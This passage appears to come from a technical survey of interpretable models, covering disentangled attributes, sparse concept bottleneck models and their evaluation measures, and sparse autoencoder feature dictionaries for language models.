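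Other participants described each attribute in one to four words. For all but one of the StylEx attributes, all the descriptions shared a word, such as "glasses" for the top attribute in the age classifier. But the first study covered only the top six attributes for each classifier, far fewer than the 40 needed for cats and dogs. The researchers also did not test whether the explanations helped people predict what a classifier would do.

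*DISSECT* (Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues, 2021) trains for distinct attributes directly. Its generator takes an image, the index of an attribute and a target probability, and edits the image until the classifier gives roughly that probability. A second network compares the image before and after the edit and guesses which attribute changed. Training penalises the generator when the guess is wrong, which discourages different attributes from producing the same edit. The method needs no attribute labels.

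In one test, a classifier accepted pictures with a red object or a cyan floor. An earlier method, extended to find two attributes, found the same one twice, while DISSECT found both colours. In another test, the researchers trained a smile classifier on photographs in which smiling people had either blond hair or a fringe, and the others had neither. DISSECT found both biases. On these photographs, a network trained afterwards identified the edited attribute 95.0% of the time for DISSECT's edits and 18.7% of the time for those of the next best method.

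Attributes can be distinct without mattering to the classifier. For the red-and-cyan test, the researchers adapted β-TCVAE, a relative of β-VAE, to use the classifier's output. The network could identify its attributes 100% of the time, but the edited images received the intended class only 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. DISSECT scored 100% and 98.7% on the same two measures.

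Attributes can also be distinct without being disentangled. A network could easily distinguish "more blond with more fringe" from "more blond with less fringe", although each mixes hair color with fringe. Ghandeharioun and colleagues did not run a study with people, and they warn that DISSECT doesn't guarantee meaningful attributes or find every bias.

### Whether disentanglement helps

Methods that learn factors by reconstructing images have not proved better than concept bottleneck models at learning named attributes. *Is Disentanglement all you need?* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2021) compared concept bottleneck models with VAEs trained on pairs of images that differ in only a few factors. Both needed labels or pairs covering almost 40% of the training images to predict the attributes with more than 60% average accuracy, though the bottleneck models needed fewer than the VAEs.

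This seems to conflict with the high alignment of GlanceNets at 1%, but the percentages may not be comparable. For the white shapes, 1% of the GlanceNet training images is about 5,900 images, while 1% was about 500 images in one of Kazhdan and colleagues' experiments. The two groups also used different measures.

Kazhdan and colleagues call factors that change many pixels "loud" and those that change few "quiet". When a shape's position varied widely, the VAEs learned its other factors much less well. The bottleneck models were much less affected because they are trained to predict every labelled attribute, however few pixels it changes.

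There is also little evidence that disentanglement improves accuracy. Locatello and colleagues compared accuracy after 100 and 10,000 training examples, and found that greater disentanglement did not reliably reduce the accuracy lost by training on fewer examples. The test was weak because few of their models disentangled the factors well and the tasks were only to recover those factors. The advantage that Lachapelle and colleagues found came from perfectly disentangled attributes and a rule that could use few of them.

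In *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?*, Dervishaj, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) studied five models that recommend items such as films or children's books. No data exist on the true factors of people's tastes, so they used groups of item tags instead. Across four datasets, disentanglement was not consistently related to recommendation quality, but it was positively related to interpretability.

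The second finding is weaker than it sounds because the researchers used the same classifiers to measure interpretability and disentanglement. They trained a classifier to predict each tag group from the attributes, and measured interpretability by how much the important attributes differed between groups. Disentanglement also rises when each attribute matters for few groups, so the two measures would probably rise together even if people found the attributes no easier to understand.

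Dervishaj and colleagues also failed to reproduce earlier disentanglement scores. An earlier paper had reported a score of 0.745 for β-VAE on film ratings, but they got 0.188, almost the same as the 0.186 of an ordinary VAE. They had tuned the models for recommendation quality, which may have favoured a small β.

Attribute labels from a vision-language model such as CLIP are cheaper than human labels but can produce mixed attributes. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested three designs that use such labels, including the label-free model of Oikarinen and colleagues and VLG-CBM. They gave every model the same expert-written list of attributes, so any difference in quality came from the labelling and training.

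They measured how accurately each model predicted the attributes, how disentangled the attributes were according to DCI, and how much extra information they leaked. To detect leakage, they predicted the class from only the attributes least related to it. If the model's scores for those attributes predicted the class better than the true values did, the scores had to contain extra information. On three datasets, the labels from vision-language models sometimes differed considerably from those of experts. Accurately predicted attributes were not reliably good in other respects. For example, a score for "bangs" can be mostly right and still change with hair colour. Models could also predict the class correctly from poor attributes.

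### When attributes go together

β-VAE and many related methods push attributes towards statistical independence, which is different from disentanglement. Independent attributes can be mixtures, as the example of *u* and *v* showed. And if large birds tend to have long bills, perfectly disentangled scores for size and bill length will be correlated.

Forcing such scores to be independent destroys information. Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, extend a 2022 result by Funke and colleagues to prove this. If two properties go together within a group of data, and training makes their representations independent within that group, at least one representation must lose information about its property. Here are the percentages from one of their examples, applied to recordings of two people walking and running:

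| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Running | 12.5% | 37.5% |

Perfect scores for activity and user would be related in the same way as activity and user themselves. User A would account for 75% of the walking recordings and 25% of the running ones, but the scores are independent only if that share is the same for both activities. If the activity score stays perfect and the user score is a yes-or-no answer, the user score must be wrong for at least 25% of all recordings. For example, it could assign a third of user A's walks to user B and a third of user B's runs to user A. A penalty meant to separate the attributes would then have made the user score depend on the activity as well.

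The two properties share about 0.19 bits of information, so the two scores together must lose at least that much, however the loss is divided between them.

A better condition is that the scores be independent among recordings of the same activity. Perfect scores meet this condition, because every walking recording has the same activity score, so that score can't reveal who is walking. Enforcing the condition requires activity labels, and Hu and Chen show that even those may not be enough. Walking includes both strolling and walking briskly, and if user B hardly ever walks briskly, pace and user are still correlated within "walking". Removing this correlation can erase the difference between a stroll and a brisk walk, a difference that helps to tell brisk walking from running.

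The method therefore groups similar recordings within each activity and requires the properties to be independent only within those groups, regrouping the recordings during training. It also weights combinations of properties differently, in case a group still contains a mixture. On seven datasets, in tests that included changes in how the properties occur together, it was on average 7.8% more accurate than the best earlier method.

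## Using only a few attributes for each decision

A model can keep hundreds of attributes and still give short explanations if only a few of them affect each decision. Some methods do this by setting most class weights to zero, while others switch attributes on and off for each image.

### Setting class weights to zero

Models with sparse class weights mostly use the *elastic net*, a penalty that combines the lasso and the ridge. If *W* holds all the class weights, training minimises

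prediction loss + λ [α‖*W*‖₁ + ½(1 − α)‖*W*‖₂²].

The lasso part, ‖*W*‖₁, is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the ridge part, ‖*W*‖₂², is the sum of their squares. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets the mix of lasso and ridge. A common choice is α = 0.99, which is almost pure lasso.

Only the lasso part produces exact zeros. For example, suppose a single weight *w* has a loss of ½(*w* − *a*)², so that it would equal *a* without a penalty, and λ = 1. The ridge alone halves the weight, so 3 becomes 1.5 and 0.8 becomes 0.4. The lasso alone moves it toward zero by 1, stopping at zero, so 3 becomes 2 and 0.8 becomes 0. The small ridge part helps when two attributes are near-duplicates, because the lasso alone may choose between them arbitrarily.

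Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, made this practical for large networks. Their solver fits a series of models with progressively weaker penalties, from one that makes every weight zero to one that leaves every weight nonzero, and the user chooses among them. An ordinary ImageNet classifier uses all 2,048 of its internal features to score each class. The sparse version used only 20 to 30 features per class, and accuracy fell from 74.03% to 72.24%. On one task, detecting insulting comments, the sparse version was more accurate than the original.

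The elastic net limits the count per class, so each class keeps the same list of attributes for every photograph.

### Switching attributes on and off for each image

A *gate* is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies an attribute's score before the class weights apply. A gate of 0 removes the attribute from an image's explanation for every class, so gates directly limit the number of active attributes.

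*Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) compares three kinds. In each, a learned linear map turns CLIP's representation of the image into one number per attribute, and the sigmoid function converts that number to a value *s* between 0 and 1.

- The *l1 gate* is *s* itself, and training penalises the sum of the gates. Since *s* never quite reaches 0, the gates shrink without closing completely.
- The *l0 gate* can close completely. The method stretches *s* to run from −0.1 to 1.1 and cuts off anything outside 0 to 1, so any *s* below about 0.083 gives exactly 0. The penalty is the expected number of gates that are not zero, which changes smoothly during training because the method adds random noise.
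- The *Bernoulli gate* is fully open with probability *s* and otherwise closed. The penalty is the divergence from a reference in which each gate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being open. A gate that is almost certain to be open costs about 9.2 nats, and one that is almost certain to be closed costs nearly nothing.

After training, the researchers use a cut-off to select the active attributes and retrain the class weights on those alone. FLINT's entropy loss also makes a few attributes stand out for each image, but it doesn't remove the others.

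Panousis and colleagues found in 2023 that Bernoulli gates often raised accuracy. On CIFAR-10, about 2 of 128 attributes were active per image, and accuracy rose from 94.45% to 95.30%. On birds, about 28 of 211 were active, and accuracy rose from 75.10% to 79.50%. On photographs of places, accuracy fell from 54.40% to 52.58%.

One likely reason a model does better with fewer attributes is that the gates themselves add information. Which gates open depends on the image and on weights trained to improve the class prediction, so the pattern of open gates can help identify the class even if the attributes' names are wrong.

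A comparison by Panousis and Marcos supports this. They used human labels to train a model to score 312 bird attributes. For each photograph, they then either kept the *K* highest-scoring attributes or used Bernoulli gates to select attributes. The last column gives the share of active attributes that human annotators had marked as present.

| Active attributes per photograph | Accuracy | Active attributes that are correct |
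|---|---|---|
| Top 8 | 34.12% | 75.4% |
| Top 16 | 47.82% | 67.6% |
| Top 32 | 60.72% | 54.7% |
| Top 64 | 70.80% | 38.3% |
| Gates, about 11 on average | 77.48% | 53.8% |

The gated model uses about 11 attributes and is far more accurate than the model that keeps the 16 highest-scoring attributes, but more of its attributes are wrong. Part of its advantage is legitimate, because gates can pick attributes that tell species apart, while the highest-scoring ones may be shared by many species. The rest probably comes from class information in the gates.

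Keeping only the highest scores also lowers the accuracy of models built to use more attributes. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested this on the label-free model, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 39.7% to 25.0% at the tightest limit on attributes.

A fixed *K* also gives easy and hard images equally long explanations. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number vary. It picks attributes one at a time from a sparse autoencoder's features, choosing those that best account for what the model still gets wrong relative to a more complex classifier. At each training step, it keeps only the first few attributes, up to a new random cut-off, so the model learns to work with any number of them. To classify an image, it adds attributes in order until its confidence in one class passes a threshold. A model can be confident and wrong, so a short explanation doesn't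 mean the answer is reliable.

### The number of effective concepts

Two models are hard to compare if one uses 5 attributes per class and the other uses 50. Srivastava and colleagues therefore compare models at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of nonzero weights per class. Their main motivation is their random-layer theorem, which shows that a dense rule on enough meaningless attributes can match any linear classifier. They recommend an NEC of 5, which they consider few enough for a person to inspect every attribute behind a decision. To reach it, they fit the elastic net at 50 penalty strengths, take the model whose NEC is closest to 5, and delete its smallest weights until the average is exactly 5.

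VLG-CBM gets its attribute labels from an object detector. A language model lists visual attributes for each class, and the detector looks for them in the training images. VLG-CBM then removes attributes the detector never finds, such as "loud music". Judged against human labels for birds, the detector found about 97% of the attributes that were present, but about 28% of its detections were wrong.

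Here is the accuracy of each method at NEC = 5 with the same CLIP network. LaBo is an earlier method that also takes its attributes from a language model.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random layer | 67.55% | 29.52% | 18.04% | 25.37% |
| LM4CV | 53.72% | 14.64% | 3.77% | 3.63% |
| LaBo | 78.69% | 44.82% | 24.27% | 41.97% |
| Label-free (LF-CBM) | 84.05% | 56.52% | 52.88% | 31.35% |
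| VLG-CBM | 88.55% | 65.73% | 59.74% | 60.38% |

LM4CV, with only five attributes for all its classes, does worse than the random layer, which has at least 512 to choose from.

How the models compare depends partly on the limit. Averaged over six limits from 5 to 30, accuracy on birds is 52.70% for the label-free model and 66.03% for VLG-CBM, which narrows the gap from 29 points to 13. The field has not settled on a limit of five. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) compares methods at an NEC of about 30, close to the upper limit of 32 attributes that one study of people suggests.

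### Showing only the top attributes

When Srivastava and colleagues cut each bird species to its five largest weights, 49% of the label-free model's predictions changed. The same cut changed 81.40% of predictions for LaBo and 98.34% for LM4CV, two methods with no limit on their weights. Only 0.12% changed for VLG-CBM, but this was nearly guaranteed because the model was already limited to about five attributes per species, which left almost nothing to cut. The test is good evidence against trimming a dense model's explanation, but little evidence of the quality of VLG-CBM's attributes.

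In an earlier test on ImageNet, Wong and colleagues kept only the ten largest weights per class. This removed weights even from the sparse model, which used 20 to 30 per class. The sparse model's accuracy fell from 72.24% to 69.78%, while the dense model's fell from 74.03% to 58.46%.

The contrast was starker for a language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. With only its top five features, the dense version's accuracy fell from 91.51% to 53.10%, close to guessing. When the researchers deleted only those five features, accuracy was still 91.28%. An explanation listing the top five would therefore have consisted of features the model didn't need.

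There were exceptions in both directions. On photographs of ten kinds of place, ten features were enough even for the dense model. On an ImageNet network trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, the sparse model's accuracy dropped from 59.99% to 45.82%.

A list of top attributes therefore explains a decision only if the remaining attributes contribute little, and a reader can't tell that from the list. The simplest safeguard is to also show the sum of the remaining contributions. In one of the bird photographs that Srivastava and colleagues examined, the label-free model's largest contribution was 2.07, while the contributions missing from the list added up to 5.12. This sum can mislead, because contributions of +10 and −10 cancel. Adding up absolute values avoids the problem.

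A complete list of the attributes behind a decision can still explain it poorly. At NEC = 5, the earlier methods' lists left out almost nothing, but some of the listed attributes were still wrong or unhelpful. Absent attributes, such as "not dark wingtips", may be true of the photograph but are also true of many other birds. They made up 23.1% of the top-five entries for the label-free model without a limit and 0.56% for VLG-CBM.

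### Counting contributions instead of weights

De Santis, Tong and colleagues objected in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (March 2026) that NEC limits how many attributes a model can use when there are few classes. With three classes, NEC = 5 allows 15 nonzero weights, so the model can use at most 15 attributes. With 200 classes, the same limit allows up to 1,000 attributes.

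A class with varied images may need a long list even if each image needs only a few attributes from it. In ImageNet, the class "pineapple" includes both plants in a field and peeled fruit. Suppose six attributes have nonzero weights for this class and make the following contributions, ignoring signs (the numbers are invented):

| Attribute | Pineapple in a field | Peeled pineapple |
|---|---|---|
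| spiky leaves | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| soil | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| rough skin | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| yellow flesh | 0.2 | 6.0 |
| plate | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| knife | 0.1 | 1.1 |

The NEC for the class is six attributes, but in each photograph three attributes account for 96% of the total, so a reader who sees only those three misses very little.

The *Number of Contributing Concepts* (NCC) counts attributes in this second way. For a given image and class, an attribute's contribution is the absolute value of its score times its weight. NCC is the fewest attributes whose contributions reach a share τ of the total, averaged over all images and classes. De Santis and colleagues use τ = 0.95, which gives a count of 3 for both photographs in the table. With τ = 1, every nonzero contribution counts, and NCC is practically the same as NEC.

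They tested the measure on a model of their own, M-CBM, which takes its attributes from the network it is meant to replace. A sparse autoencoder finds features in that network's activations. A multimodal language model (GPT-4.1) names each feature from example images and then labels about 1,000 images for it. A new layer learns to predict those labels, and the elastic net connects the attributes to the classes. Here is how M-CBM did under each limit:

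| Images | Classes | Attributes used, NEC = 5 | Attributes used, NCC = 5 | Accuracy, NEC = 5 | Accuracy, NCC = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 7 | 29 | 47 | 69.38% | 72.75% |
| Birds | 200 | 253 | 271 | 72.54% | 73.70% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 2,343 | 2,572 | 71.23% | 72.18% |

The gain is largest for skin lesions, which have the fewest classes, as the objection predicts. However, NCC = 5 is also the looser limit. A model with five nonzero weights per class never needs more than five attributes to reach 95%, so some of the extra accuracy comes from having more weights. The 5% that NCC leaves out could also change a close decision.

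At NCC = 5, M-CBM was more accurate than the other methods in the comparison:

| Method | Skin lesions | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free (LF-CBM) | 61.44% | 58.08% | 62.20% |
| DN-CBM (sparse-autoencoder features from CLIP) | 43.92% | 48.12% | 60.23% |
| VLG-CBM, modified | 64.55% | 69.12% | too costly to run |
| M-CBM | 72.75% | 73.70% | 72.18% |
| Original network | 79.37% | 76.67% | 76.15% |

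De Santis and colleagues modified VLG-CBM because they found that it leaks class information into the attributes. Its detector looks for an attribute only in images of the classes for which the language model suggested it. If "hooked bill" is listed for only one species, every positive example shows that species, so learning the attribute is almost the same as learning the species. With random phrases such as "bird pizza" in place of the attributes, VLG-CBM still nearly matched the original network's accuracy on birds at an NCC of about 1.5. The modified version looks for every attribute in every image. Accuracy then dropped substantially, and real attributes did only slightly better than random phrases at low NCC.

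This weakens the case for VLG-CBM's results at NEC = 5. Srivastava and colleagues compared VLG-CBM with a random layer, which does not benefit from class-based labels. Random phrases that go through the same labelling process are a fairer control, and on birds they did about as well as real attributes. In separate tests, Debole and colleagues found that VLG-CBM avoided leakage on one dataset but had 92% leakage on photographs of celebrities.

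A low count by either measure doesn't rule out leakage. M-CBM clearly beat its random-phrase version at an NCC of 3 to 5, but the two had similar accuracy from about 10 upwards. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that models with random phrases do much better than chance even at low NCC.

### Clarity and trust

NEC and NCC measure how many attributes a model uses but not whether those attributes are really in the image. Panousis and Marcos combine both concerns in a score they call *Clarity*, the harmonic mean of three numbers between 0 and 1:

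Clarity = 3 / (1/*S* + 1/*P* + 1/*A*).

*S* is sparsity, the share of the attribute set that is inactive for an average image. *P* is precision, the share of active attributes that human annotators marked as present. *A* is classification accuracy. Their harmonic mean is low if any of them is low, so a model can't make up for wrong attributes with high accuracy.

Two of their bird models show the difference. Both draw on the same 312 attributes.

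| | CLIP scores, l0 gates | Scores learned from human labels, Bernoulli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.2% | 77.5% |
| Sparsity | 83.7% | 96.6% |
| Active attributes per image | about 51 | about 11 |
| Precision | 15.3% | 53.8% |
| Clarity | 0.33 | 0.72 |

An ordinary average of the three parts would make the models look much closer, at 0.61 for the first and 0.76 for the second. The more accurate model's precision of 15.3% is only slightly better than picking attributes at random, since about 10.6% were correct when Panousis and Marcos treated nearly all 312 attributes as active.

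One weakness of Clarity is that it measures sparsity as a percentage of the attribute set. Adding 4,000 attributes that never became active would raise the first model's sparsity from 83.7% to about 99%, but its explanations would still contain 51 attributes. Clarity also requires human labels for every image, which few datasets have.

To see whether Clarity matches people's judgments, the researchers showed 30 bird images to each of 50 participants. For each image, participants saw a model's active attributes and their contributions, then judged whether the model had classified the bird correctly. Answers ranged from −2 ("I'm almost sure it's WRONG") to 2 ("I'm almost sure it's RIGHT"), and the average for each model was its trust score.

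| Measure | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.97 |
| Precision | 0.94 |
| Sparsity | 0.63 |
| Accuracy | −0.47 |

The correlations for sparsity and accuracy were not statistically significant. A shorter explanation alone was thus not a reliable way to gain people's trust.

Each of these correlations rests on only eight points, one per model, since the researchers drew 100 images and obtained 800 pairs of an image and a model's attributes. The points also fall into two groups. Models with scores learned from human labels averaged 0.79 for trust and 0.56 for Clarity, while those with CLIP scores averaged −0.03 and 0.25. Any measure that separates the two groups will correlate strongly with trust.

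The study also provides only weak evidence for including sparsity in the formula. Leaving sparsity out gave about the same correlation, and the versions with the highest correlation, 0.98, gave it little weight. Precision explains most of the result, perhaps because people can often see when an attribute doesn't fit.

Trust is also different from understanding. The trust score rises whenever people think a model is right, even if it is wrong, so a convincing list of attributes beside a wrong answer would raise the score and mislead the reader. Asking people to predict what the model will do is a better test of understanding.

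In 2021, Wong and colleagues tested whether people could predict an ImageNet classifier's output from five of its features. They showed online workers five features that a sparse or dense model used for some class, as pictures with their weights, but not the name of the class. The workers then chose which of three photographs the model would rate as most typical of the class. They were right 63.0% of the time for the sparse model and 35.6% for the dense one, where guessing would give 33.3%. Five features are a much larger share of a sparse model's list than of a dense model's 2,048, so the workers had more of the relevant information for the sparse model. This is the practical advantage of a sparse rule, although the test doesn't show how well people would have done if they had seen all 20 or 30 features.

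## Large feature dictionaries for language models

People can list the attributes for a bird classifier in advance, but not for a language model, because the text it predicts could be about anything. A language model's individual neurons also looked like poor attributes, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Around 2023, researchers therefore began using sparse autoencoders to learn thousands or millions of attributes from the model's internal activations. Papers on this method call each attribute a *feature* and the attribute set a *dictionary*.

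### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every layer, it represents each token as a list of *d* numbers, *x*. A sparse autoencoder computes *k* feature scores from this list and then rebuilds the list from the scores:

*f* = σ(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d

Each column of *W*_d is one feature's direction, so the reconstruction *x̂* is a constant plus a sum of directions, each multiplied by its feature's score. In the simplest version, σ turns negative values into zero. A feature is active on a token if its score is above zero. Training minimises

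‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ*f*ᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second pushes most scores to exactly zero, as the lasso does with class weights. Many newer versions instead set the number of active features directly. For example, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) uses BatchTopK, which keeps the highest scores across a whole batch of tokens. This fixes the average number of active features per token, but a complicated token can have more than a simple one.

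One public dictionary for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has 25,000 features for describing activations, each a list of 768 numbers. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) reports that about 65 features are active on each token and that the reconstruction explains 93% of the variance in the activations.

With so many features, the dictionary must limit how many are active at once. Otherwise it could copy all 768 numbers and reconstruct them perfectly, even if none of the features meant anything. Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabelled data alone can't identify the real factors, so such a method also needs an extra assumption, which here is sparsity.

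### Active count against reconstruction error

For a dictionary of a given size, allowing more active features lowers the reconstruction error. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, trained several kinds of dictionary on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and also tested a public one:

| Dictionary | Inactive features | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
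| ReLU (the loss above) | 49.6% | 98.7% |
| SpADE (scores based on distance) | 96.9% | 90.6% |
| Top-K (fixed active count) | 99.4% | 78.1% |
| Public dictionary, trained on far more text | 99.6% | 93.6% |

The ReLU dictionary reconstructs almost perfectly, but about half of its features are active at once, so its explanations are too long for anyone to read. The public dictionary does better than the Top-K one on both measures, which suggests that the trade-off curve depends on how a dictionary is trained as well as on the number of active features.

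A larger dictionary can reach a lower error with the same number of active features, or the same error with fewer. In small models of artificial languages, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues found that the error fell as a power law in dictionary size, so each doubling cut it by the same percentage (*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, 2024).

A dictionary of unlimited size could have one feature for every possible text. The number of active features would then be 1 and the error 0, but each feature would only restate the input. Neither measure would show this problem. Even in much smaller dictionaries, both can improve while the features become less useful.

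### Splitting and absorption

*Feature splitting* happens when one general feature becomes many narrow ones. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a punctuation feature, which a larger dictionary may replace with separate features for full stops, commas and question marks. Each of these is easy to understand, but the larger dictionary has no feature for punctuation in general, even if the model uses that concept. Bussmann and colleagues also cite a finding that when a dictionary doubles in size, only about a third of the larger one's features represent new concepts.

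In *absorption*, the general feature remains in the dictionary but does not fire on some inputs it should cover, because a more specific feature fires on them instead. Bussmann and colleagues found an example in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, one fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names such as "Lily" and "Sue". The matching feature in a dictionary of 1,000 no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. Someone using the larger dictionary to check why the model wrote "she" after "Lily" could therefore miss that the model treats Lily as a female name.

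Sparsity encourages a dictionary to combine directions into a single feature, because fewer features are then active. Suppose the activation for "Lily" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "female" and one for what is particular to Lily. The dictionary can reconstruct this activation perfectly with two active features, one for each direction, or with a single "Lily" feature whose direction is the sum of the two.

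The same incentive can lead a dictionary to merge independent properties into one feature. A dictionary with a feature for "red triangle" can represent a red triangle with one active feature instead of two, one for "red" and one for "triangle". Such composite features make each explanation shorter, but they don't separate the properties as disentangled attributes would.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues' remedy is a *Matryoshka* autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls. In their main experiment, the dictionary has 65,536 features. The first 2,048 must reconstruct the activation on their own, as must the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and the full set. Training minimises the sum of the five reconstruction errors.

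In the "Lily" example, suppose that "female" is among the first 2,048 features and "Lily" comes later. A feature has the same score in every reconstruction, so switching off "female" now has a cost:

| Active features | Active count | Error, full dictionary | Error, first 2,048 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| "female" and "Lily" | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| "Lily" only | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The small dictionary doesn't include the "Lily" feature, so it performs better if the "female" feature stays active. General features therefore tend to come first, and later ones add detail.

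The experiments tested this on Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active features per token. They measured absorption by finding features that represent a token's first letter and checking how often a feature for a specific word activated instead.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
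| Training time | 1 | about 1.5 |

Keeping general features active when narrower ones could do the same job lowers the variance explained by two points. This loss may have little effect on the language model. When the researchers fed the reconstructions back into the model, it predicted text about as well with either dictionary, especially when more features were active.

As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, Matryoshka dictionaries also improved or stayed stable on almost all the measures, while other designs often got worse. But there is little evidence that people would find Matryoshka features easier to understand. The researchers had a language model rate interpretability, and Matryoshka features scored about the same as BatchTopK ones. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nesting does not fully solve the problems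 of sparse autoencoders, and their features still need to become less redundant and more stable.

### The cost of saying which features fired

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose judging a dictionary by how many bits it takes to send someone the activations. This *description length* includes the cost of naming the active features, which rises with the size of the dictionary. Naming one feature out of *k* takes log₂ *k* bits, so:

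- 50 active features out of 16,384 take at most 50 × 14 = 700 bits to name.
- 25 active features out of 1,048,576 take at most 25 × 20 = 500 bits.

The second dictionary is 64 times as large, but each name takes only six more bits, and there are half as many names. These figures are upper limits because the order of the names doesn't matter. Counting only combinations gives about 486 and 416 bits, a much smaller gap. A code with shorter names for frequent features could reduce both further.

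Names are only part of the message, because the recipient also needs each active feature's score. If a score takes *B* bits, the upper limit becomes

active count × (*B* + log₂ *k*).

With *B* = 7, the two totals are 1,050 and 675 bits per token.

The recipient also needs the dictionary. For GPT-2, each feature's direction is a list of 768 numbers. At 8 bits per number, the smaller dictionary takes about 0.1 billion bits and the larger one about 6.4 billion. The larger one uses 375 fewer bits per token, so its total description becomes shorter after about 17 million tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave out the dictionary's size because it becomes negligible with enough data. That is reasonable for a computer, but a person who wants to understand a few decisions will never read 17 million tokens, and a million features are too many to learn.

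A fair comparison also requires the two dictionaries to have the same reconstruction error. A short message may still be hard to understand, so Ayonrinde and colleagues add the condition that a reader can interpret each feature separately.

For the public GPT-2 dictionary, with 65 active features out of 25,000, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 numbers directly would take 5,376. A dictionary at the other extreme would have an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. The paper reports 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but the formula gives about 2,006. The GPT-2 dictionary still needs the fewest bits, although the comparison favours it slightly because its reconstruction isn't perfect.

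In an experiment on handwritten digits, dictionaries of different sizes reached the same reconstruction error but learned different features. Narrow dictionaries with many active features learned small fragments of digits, and very wide ones with few active features learned nearly whole digits. The dictionary with the shortest description learned strokes that several digits share, which are probably the easiest of the three for a person to use.

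Description length can also show when splitting is worthwhile. Suppose two properties each occur in 10% of inputs. A dictionary can have one feature for each property, or three features that never fire together: "only the first", "only the second" and "both".

| Inputs with both properties | Average active count, 2 features | Average active count, 3 features | Bits, 2 features | Bits, 3 features |
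|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Three features always give a lower active count, but they shorten the description only if the properties occur together often enough. In the first row, where the properties are independent, they make it slightly longer. Description length also favours hierarchies. If "bird" can fire only when "animal" does, the message needs to include information about "bird" only when "animal" is active, which saves bits even though more features are active.

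### Testing dictionaries on known concepts

Researchers rarely know which concepts a language model uses, so they can't easily check whether a dictionary has found them. Mueller and colleagues addressed this problem by using a grammar to generate sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area (for example, active, past, negative and fantasy). They looked for these concepts in dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B and a smaller model, Pythia-70M.

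By the DCI scores, disentanglement was high but compactness was low, with each concept spread over many features.

To find out how many features each concept needs, the researchers trained linear rules to predict it from at most *K* features, with *K* up to 50. For most dictionaries, the predictions stopped improving much at about 10 features. The ReLU dictionaries were still improving between 10 and 50, and rules that used the model's raw activations also needed more than 10. Dictionaries therefore make explanations shorter, but an explanation that shows one feature for "past tense" may leave out much of what the model represents about tense. A decision that depends on three simple concepts could take around 30 features to explain.

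Linear rules that used all the activations and were trained on labels for each concept did better than any dictionary, unless two concepts were almost perfectly correlated in the training data. Someone who already knows which concepts to look for may therefore not need a dictionary.

The researchers also tested the effect of changing a feature, a technique known as *steering*. For each concept, they set the most closely related feature to five times its highest value in training and measured how much the model's representation of every concept changed. *Selectivity* is the change in the intended concept divided by the total change in the others.

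| Dictionary | Average selectivity, Pythia-70M | Average selectivity, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Sparse shift (trained on differences between sentences) | 0.29 | 0.37 |

A score of 0.45 means the side effects add up to about 2.2 times the intended effect. They are spread over seven to nine other values, such as "past tense" or "positive sentiment", so each is typically much smaller than the intended effect. But they are common, and the high disentanglement scores did not reveal them. A feature can respond to a single concept in the input and still affect several in the output.

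The side effects were at least predictable, since changing two features at once produced almost exactly the sum of the two separate changes. Choosing features by their estimated effect on the output made the changes larger but slightly less selective. The study covers only four concepts in artificial sentences. Pushing a feature to five times its maximum is also drastic, so side effects may be smaller in ordinary use.

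Some features have little or no effect on the model's output. In experiments with artificial languages, Menon and colleagues found a feature that fired only on adjectives, but changing its score had essentially no effect on how many adjectives the model produced.

### From features to circuits

A list of active features shows what the model represents at one layer, but not how it gets from the input to its answer. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) presents *attribution graphs*, which map how features affect later features and the output for a single prompt. To build a graph, the method first creates a replacement model in which sparse features stand in for the multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of a language model that contain its neurons.

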